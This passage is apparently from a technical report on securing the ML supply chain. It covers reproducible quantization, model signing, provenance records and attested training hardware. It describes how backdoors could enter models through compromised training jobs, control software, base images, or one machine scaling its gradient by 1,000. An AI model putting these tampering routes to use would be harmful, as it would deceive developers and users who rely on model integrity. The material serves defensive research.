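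A developer checking its own run for intruders already has the data and weights, so it can replay segments directly and doesn't need the secrecy that makes these proofs attractive. Proofs are more useful when the developer has to convince an outsider without sharing the model.

The newer methods differ most in how large a model they have handled and how much they slow the trainer:

| Method | How it checks training | Model size | Cost to the trainer |
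|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Exact replay of sampled steps on matching hardware | Up to 14 billion parameters, adapters only | 13% to 50% more time at 7 billion |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Exact replay of any step on several kinds of hardware | 1.61 billion, trained from scratch | About 5 times as long, before hashing |
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprint of every update and replay of 1% | Up to 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time |
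| zkDL | Mathematical proof of every update | 10 million | Up to a second per update |

The costs are not directly comparable because the teams used different hardware and tasks. None of the teams in the table has tested a model near the size of Meta's OPT-175B.

### Rebuilding quantized models

Most people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy, often one made by a volunteer. Liu and Tsai asked how many of these copies an outsider could rebuild. GGUF is a popular format for quantized models, and they took the 200 most-downloaded collections of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights, which left 198.

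None of the 198 GGUF releases included enough information to rebuild the file with certainty. An outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of them, but every release lacked full details of the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and rounding settings. The GGUF format has no fields for these details, and only 19 model pages named the version of llama.cpp, the program that performs the conversion.

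The result reflects poor records more than inherent difficulty. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections that had published their inputs. They rebuilt one using only the information on the publisher's page. After supplying two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of the eight exactly.

One missing setting was the precision used to store each part of the model. The publisher's label named a standard preset, but for the newer models the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. Liu and Tsai could copy the list of precisions from the finished file. The other missing setting was whether the compiler rounded once or twice when computing *a* × *b* + *c*, a difference that RepOps also has to control.

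Liu and Tsai got the seven matches on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. On an Apple computer, they got five. Two additional failures came from blocks of zeros that the two processors stored as different bytes with the same numerical value. The one file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapted itself to the processor it was compiled on, and Liu and Tsai could not find the publisher's exact environment.

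Calibration files identify which weights matter most when a program quantizes a model. An attempt to recreate one from the same model and text matched none of its 186 entries exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.005%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in the quantized model. Publishers therefore have to supply the original calibration file and its hash, because describing how they made it is not enough.

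These problems look easier to fix than those of large training runs. In the version of llama.cpp that Liu and Tsai studied most closely, turning off the combined rounding made the tested conversions identical on both types of processor. This increased the model's perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. However, llama.cpp does not turn it off by default. Ordinary software once had similar problems, but after a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical in repeated builds.

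### Which steps are worth repeating

Quantization is better suited to rebuilding than pretraining is because it has few inputs, runs on an ordinary processor, and takes little enough computation to repeat in full. It also gave identical results every time Liu and Tsai repeated it with the same program on the same machine. A full rebuild catches even one changed bit. Liu and Tsai considered checking random parts of each file instead, but rejected the idea because the fewer changes an attacker makes, the more parts an auditor has to check. Sampling works badly on a training run for the same reason.

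Repeating the conversion also fits the way people obtain converted model files, because a volunteer's signature doesn't show that a copy came from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever converts the model sign a list of all the inputs, so that independent rebuilders can repeat the conversion and publish whether their hashes match. Users then wouldn't have to rebuild anything themselves.

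Other short steps are good candidates for reproduction, including the data preparation that Cesarano and Monperrus would check by hash. Liu and Tsai repeated one model's conversion from the original developer's format to GGUF, which happens before quantization, and their result matched the published file exactly.

A small fine-tuning job may be short enough to repeat in full, which avoids the risk of choosing the wrong segments to check. The company in the earlier example, which trained a model on 20,000 complaints about refunds, would need 1,875 steps for the first stage. Xia and colleagues measured 3.8 seconds per deterministic step when training an adapter on a model of the same size. At that speed, one GPU could repeat the whole stage in about two hours, assuming the company also trained an adapter and its complaints were no longer than the texts in their test.

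Rebuilding the later steps leaves the earlier ones unchecked. If the original checkpoint contains a backdoor, even one that activates only after quantization, a perfect match would confirm that the volunteer converted the checkpoint correctly, but users would still receive the attacker's model.

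## Signed records and attested hardware for checkpoints

When a training run is too long to repeat, anyone who receives the checkpoint has to rely on evidence from the run itself. Different kinds of evidence support different claims, and it is easy to read too much into a valid signature.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Did Orion's customers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed this file since its publisher signed it | A signature over the file's hash | Yes |
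| This file came from this declared process | A signed provenance record | No |
| The process ran on this unmodified machine | A statement signed by the machine's hardware | No |

SolarWinds' signature on Orion showed only that the software came from SolarWinds and had not been altered since signing, which was true. A signed provenance record, which describes how software was built, would have misled customers because it is reliable only if the build server is running the expected software. Only evidence about the build server could have shown that something else was running there.

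The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry group's paper, divides claims about models differently, into claims about integrity, provenance, and properties such as a test score. It has no separate category for the state of the machine. The paper also cites SolarWinds as an example of attackers signing malicious files with a leaked key, which conflicts with the published investigations. SolarWinds signed the backdoored file itself, so the intruders didn't need the key. The difference matters because the short-lived certificates the paper goes on to describe protect against stolen keys but would not have stopped SUNSPOT.

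### How model signing works

A published model is usually a folder containing weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer and sometimes program files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and the Coalition for Secure AI explains the steps in more detail.

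The signing program first computes a hash of every file. It can process several files at once and split a very large file into parts, hashing each part. It then writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, always in the same order and layout, so that the same model always produces the same manifest.

Next, the program signs the manifest. It stores the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. Publishers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The key expires soon afterward, so it would be useless to someone who stole it later.

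Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. Google argues that this lets anyone look for signatures on malicious files and prevents a publisher from secretly giving different users different models. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make. A SolarWinds-style attack would not produce a suspicious entry, because the publisher would sign the altered model at the expected time with its usual account.

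To check a model, the user's program verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The user must also specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can easily sign a malicious model with a valid signature of their own. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address.

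### Who signs models, and at what point

Hugging Face has long let people sign uploads with GPG, an older signing tool. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably because managing the keys is laborious and signing slows the upload. OMS and Sigstore are meant to remove most of that work.

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs Granite models but still describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but the integration it describes is a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity.

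Nvidia signs models just before publication, after training, optimization and packaging, so a change during any of those steps would receive a valid signature, as the change to Orion did. Nvidia illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that Nvidia released that copy, but not that the copy matches the weights Meta produced.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends signing again at publication. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the account that trains a model from the one that publishes it, since the trainer may have reason to distrust the publisher or the storage in between. Even an early signature protects the checkpoint only from the end of training onward. Google's guarantee to users begins, "Assuming the training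 infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

### Checking a model as it loads

A signature helps only if somebody checks it, ideally right before using the file. Checking it requires hashing the file, which takes time for a large model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025).

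Malware could also alter the weights after an ordinary processor checks the file, because the computer then has to copy them to the GPU. SUNSPOT could similarly have swapped a source file after a hermetic build had checked it.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so it checks the copy that the model will use. One of its methods is a Merkle tree, which divides the model into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. A model with 1,024 blocks takes 2,047 hashes on the first pass. If fine-tuning then changes one block, Sentry needs only 11 new hashes. Sentry checked models up to 269 times as fast as a CPU-based baseline, and datasets up to 180 times as fast.

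Sentry can also sign checkpoints during training, but to do so it copies the private signing key into GPU memory. SLSA L3, however, requires the platform to keep that key out of the job's reach. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signing machines are secure, so their design does not cover malware in the training job.

### What a checkpoint's provenance record needs

A signed manifest identifies a model's files but doesn't show where they came from. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists six groups of facts to record about a training run: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware, and details of the run such as its start time and a hash of its logs. Google's internal catalog gives every version of a model or dataset a unique identifier, an owner, a format and a location.

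Neither list has a field for restarts or for changes staff make during a run. The record of OPT-175B shows why such fields are necessary. Meta's team restarted that run dozens of times and changed its settings along the way.

This example describes the first stage of the small fine-tuning job discussed earlier, in which a company trains a model on 20,000 refund complaints. In this version, a machine fails after step 1,000. The names, dates and shortened hashes are invented.

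| Field | Example entry | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | refund-model, version 7, manifest hash 9c41… | Platform |
| Format | SafeTensors, no program files | Platform, after a scan |
| Base checkpoint | Hash e07b…, with the hash of its own provenance record | Platform |
| Data | 20,000 complaints, copy of 2 March 2026, hash 51da… | Platform |
| Data preparation | Cleaning script, revision a83f | Platform |
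| Training code | Revision 7d20, approved by two engineers | Source repository |
| Software | Container image c6f8…, lock file 18be… | Platform |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.0001, batch size 32, three passes, seed 48213 | Reviewed configuration file |
| Hardware | One server with eight GPUs, driver and firmware versions | Platform |
| Account | train-refunds | Control software |
| First part of the run | Steps 1 to 1,000, ended by a hardware failure, saved checkpoint b2e9… | Control software |
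| Second part of the run | Steps 1,001 to 1,875, started from checkpoint b2e9… | Control software |
| Changes and remote access during the run | None | Control software |
| Logs | Start and end times, hash of the log file | Platform |
| Signature | Made with a key the training job cannot use | Control software |

The last column is as important as the entries, because malware inside the job could falsify anything the training script supplied. An auditor can use the two entries for checkpoint b2e9… to confirm that the run continued from the checkpoint it had saved. The auditor can also use the record of the base checkpoint to follow the model's history back to an earlier organization, if that organization kept a record too.

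*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes recording only a hash of some details, including the random seeds and the driver version. A company can then keep these details private and later reveal them to an auditor, who can check them against the hash. A detail with few plausible values would be poorly hidden, because an outsider could hash each value and see which one matched.

Official guidance calls for much of this information but doesn't prescribe such a record. SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, extends NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to generative AI. It recommends that developers track the provenance of their models and training data, check the data for poisoning and tampering, and provide hashes or signatures for their models. These recommendations don't require hardware evidence about the training machines.

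Developers also have several formats to choose from. OMS manifests use in-toto, a format software companies already use for signed statements about builds. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses in-toto to record facts about training and CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials format, to record facts about the release. The Coalition for Secure AI also considers SPDX, an international standard for bills of materials, and C2PA, which news organizations adopted to show where photographs came from.

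The OMS specification standardizes how a model is signed more than how its history is recorded. In June 2025, its developers still planned to add fields for training data sources and hardware. A year later, *Attesting LLM Pipelines* described a unified framework for software and AI provenance as an open challenge.

### Google's rules for production code and models

Google has required such records for ordinary software for more than a decade. Its system, Binary Authorization for Borg, controls what may run on Borg, the software that manages Google's production clusters. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that the system's rule against one-person changes was meant to guard against malicious employees and outsiders who had taken over an employee's computer.

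After several people approve a code change, a build system that Google has hardened against tampering must build the program and create a tamper-evident record of the source code it used. Software checks these requirements automatically, so teams don't have to remember to check them.

In April 2024, Google was extending this approach to models. Its signed provenance ties each model to the service account that trained it, which belongs to an application rather than a person. Google plans to check every model against the expected signing keys so that an insider cannot overwrite the weights unnoticed.

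This would expose an attack like the one in which Hawkins replaced stored model files, but not malware inside the training job, because the malware would run under the correct service account and Google would sign the result.

Chaudhuri and colleagues claim that Binary Authorization for Borg and SLSA together address nearly every risk in their paper. But they admit that the higher SLSA levels are especially hard to achieve for models, because training is "long, resource-intensive, and difficult to sandbox". Those are the levels meant to protect the build while it runs, so the claim is too optimistic for training.

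Other organizations could apply a similar rule to models they download. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a "promotion gate" that decides whether a model may enter a trusted environment. The gate checks signatures and records, scans the files, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run commands, the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing.

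The proposal includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet. One planned test uses backdoored checkpoints, though subtle backdoors may pass, according to the proposal. A model from a compromised training platform would be particularly hard to catch, since its format, signature and records could all be in order.

### How hardware can vouch for a computation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The rest of the computer cannot normally read or change the memory of a program running there. In newer designs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the protected area holds an entire virtual machine. An administrator of the physical server can stop that virtual machine but should not be able to see or alter what it is doing.

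The hardware also measures what it runs, which here means computing hashes. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents and keeps the result where ordinary software cannot overwrite it. The system can add later components to a running measurement:

new value = hash(old value followed by the component's hash)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A later program cannot remove an earlier component from the measurement, because that would require reversing the hash.

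To check the machine, someone sends it a random number. The processor returns a report containing the measurements and that number, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The number shows that the report isn't an old copy from when the machine was clean. The person then compares the measurements with the values the approved software should produce.

To connect this report with a checkpoint, the training program creates a signing key inside the TEE and includes the public half in the report. It uses the private half to sign the hashes of the checkpoint, data, code and settings together. A user can then verify that the measured program signed the checkpoint.

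The same method works for compiling software. In an attestable build, a vendor compiles the program inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a record of the compiler and its environment. Nobody has to repeat the build to check it, so it doesn't matter if timestamps make each output different. This helps even more with training, where making runs repeatable can be expensive. But users have to trust the chip and its manufacturer, while an independent rebuild can use a different company's hardware.

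### Atlas, a prototype for attested training

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this method to the whole process of making a model. The system, developed at Intel Labs, is for companies that rent computing power from a provider they don't fully trust.

Atlas hashes every file that enters or leaves a step, such as data preparation or fine-tuning, and runs the step inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). When the step finishes, Atlas uses a key from the TEE to sign a record of what happened. Each record includes the hashes of the records for the step's inputs, so the records form a chain. Atlas adds each record to a log in which changes to old entries can be detected.

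Before the next step uses a file, Atlas checks who signed the file's record and whether its hash is correct. It then checks the hardware evidence for the step that produced the file, and follows the chain back as far as the user's policy requires. The log can hold the correct hash of a container image or a public dataset in advance, but not that of a new checkpoint, because nobody knows the checkpoint's hash until training finishes. The evidence for a new checkpoint therefore depends on the hardware report and the records of its inputs.

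The prototype uses Intel TDX and works with Kubeflow, a common program for managing machine-learning jobs. The researchers tested it by fine-tuning two language models, BERT and the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mostly because of the time needed to write the records. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite separate research in which fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 inside TEEs reduced performance by less than 10%.

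These results, from performance tests that Spoczynski and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that the overhead of attestation is acceptable for small jobs on ordinary processors. They provide less evidence about security, because the researchers argue that the design resists attacks but do not report attacking it. The design assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, and it does not cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

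### GPUs and large clusters

Most of the work in training a large model happens on GPUs, outside the processor that Intel TDX protects. Atlas protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but it does not attest the GPU. Malware that altered the GPU's memory could change the weights, and the processor's report would still be correct.

Later in 2025, Spoczynski and Melara designed a system that hashes models on GPUs. It works on current hardware, but they list hardware attestation as a future feature that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's method for extending a protected virtual machine to a GPU. GPU attestation already exists outside their design. Since its H100 generation, Nvidia has offered a protected mode in which a GPU can produce a signed report on its own state.

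A report on one GPU does not cover a whole training run. If a job uses 1,000 machines, each must prove its state to the others before they exchange gradients, and again whenever a replacement joins after a failure. Spoczynski and colleagues leave this to future work, which would need rules for checking machines against each other and for protecting the messages between them.

One unchecked machine could be enough to affect the whole model. If 1,000 machines each compute a gradient and the job averages the results, a compromised machine can multiply its malicious change by 1,000 so that the average contains the full change. Limits on the size of each update might catch a change that large, but an attacker could spread it over many steps. A record that covers only 999 of the machines would therefore be a poor guarantee that no one tampered with the model.

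### What an implant like SUNSPOT could still change

Of the defenses in this section, attested hardware comes closest to what SolarWinds lacked. If the company had compiled Orion in a TEE, a program on the host server could not have read the compiler's memory to learn which product it was building. The program could still have swapped a source file in shared storage, so the TEE would have had to hash and compile the same copy in its own memory. With that precaution, SUNSPOT would have had to get inside the TEE.

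An intruder could put the implant in the base image of the protected machine. The hardware would measure the implant along with everything else, which would expose the attack if the user had the correct measurement from a clean copy of the image. But if the company calculated the expected value from the infected image, the hardware's measurement would always match it. Someone therefore has to rebuild the image independently to get the correct value, which takes much less computation than repeating a training run.

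Even a clean image protects the start of a run better than the weeks that follow. If an intruder entered the protected machine through a flaw in a network program on the tenth day and changed the loss computation in memory, the startup measurement would stay the same. Atlas monitors the job while it runs, which might help, but only if the monitor recognizes the change and the intruder can't switch it off.

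Like a hermetic job, a TEE would accept documents that were poisoned before someone recorded the dataset's hash. The hardware report, the provenance record and the signature would all be correct. Attestation helps more against later tampering, such as a swapped file, and against the data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues. To prevent the ordering attack, the program inside the TEE has to choose the order itself, using random numbers that the surrounding server can't influence.

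The control software that decides which jobs to start usually runs outside the TEE. An implant there could add a poisoned dataset, change a setting or start from a different base checkpoint. The protected machine would record the hash of whatever it received, so the record would be accurate even though the inputs had been tampered with. A user would notice only by comparing the record with a list of approved inputs from a separate source. If the control software also supplied that list, the implant could change the list to match the altered inputs.

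The control software could also misreport events outside the TEE, such as who requested a restart. Replacing a checkpoint during that restart would be harder, because the hash signed during the first part of the run would not match the hash reported when the second part loaded its checkpoint.

A developer could reduce the control software's power by having two engineers approve and sign the list of inputs on computers outside the training platform before the run. The protected machine would start only if its inputs matched the signed list. An intruder would have to deceive both engineers, or tamper with the data and code before the engineers approved them.
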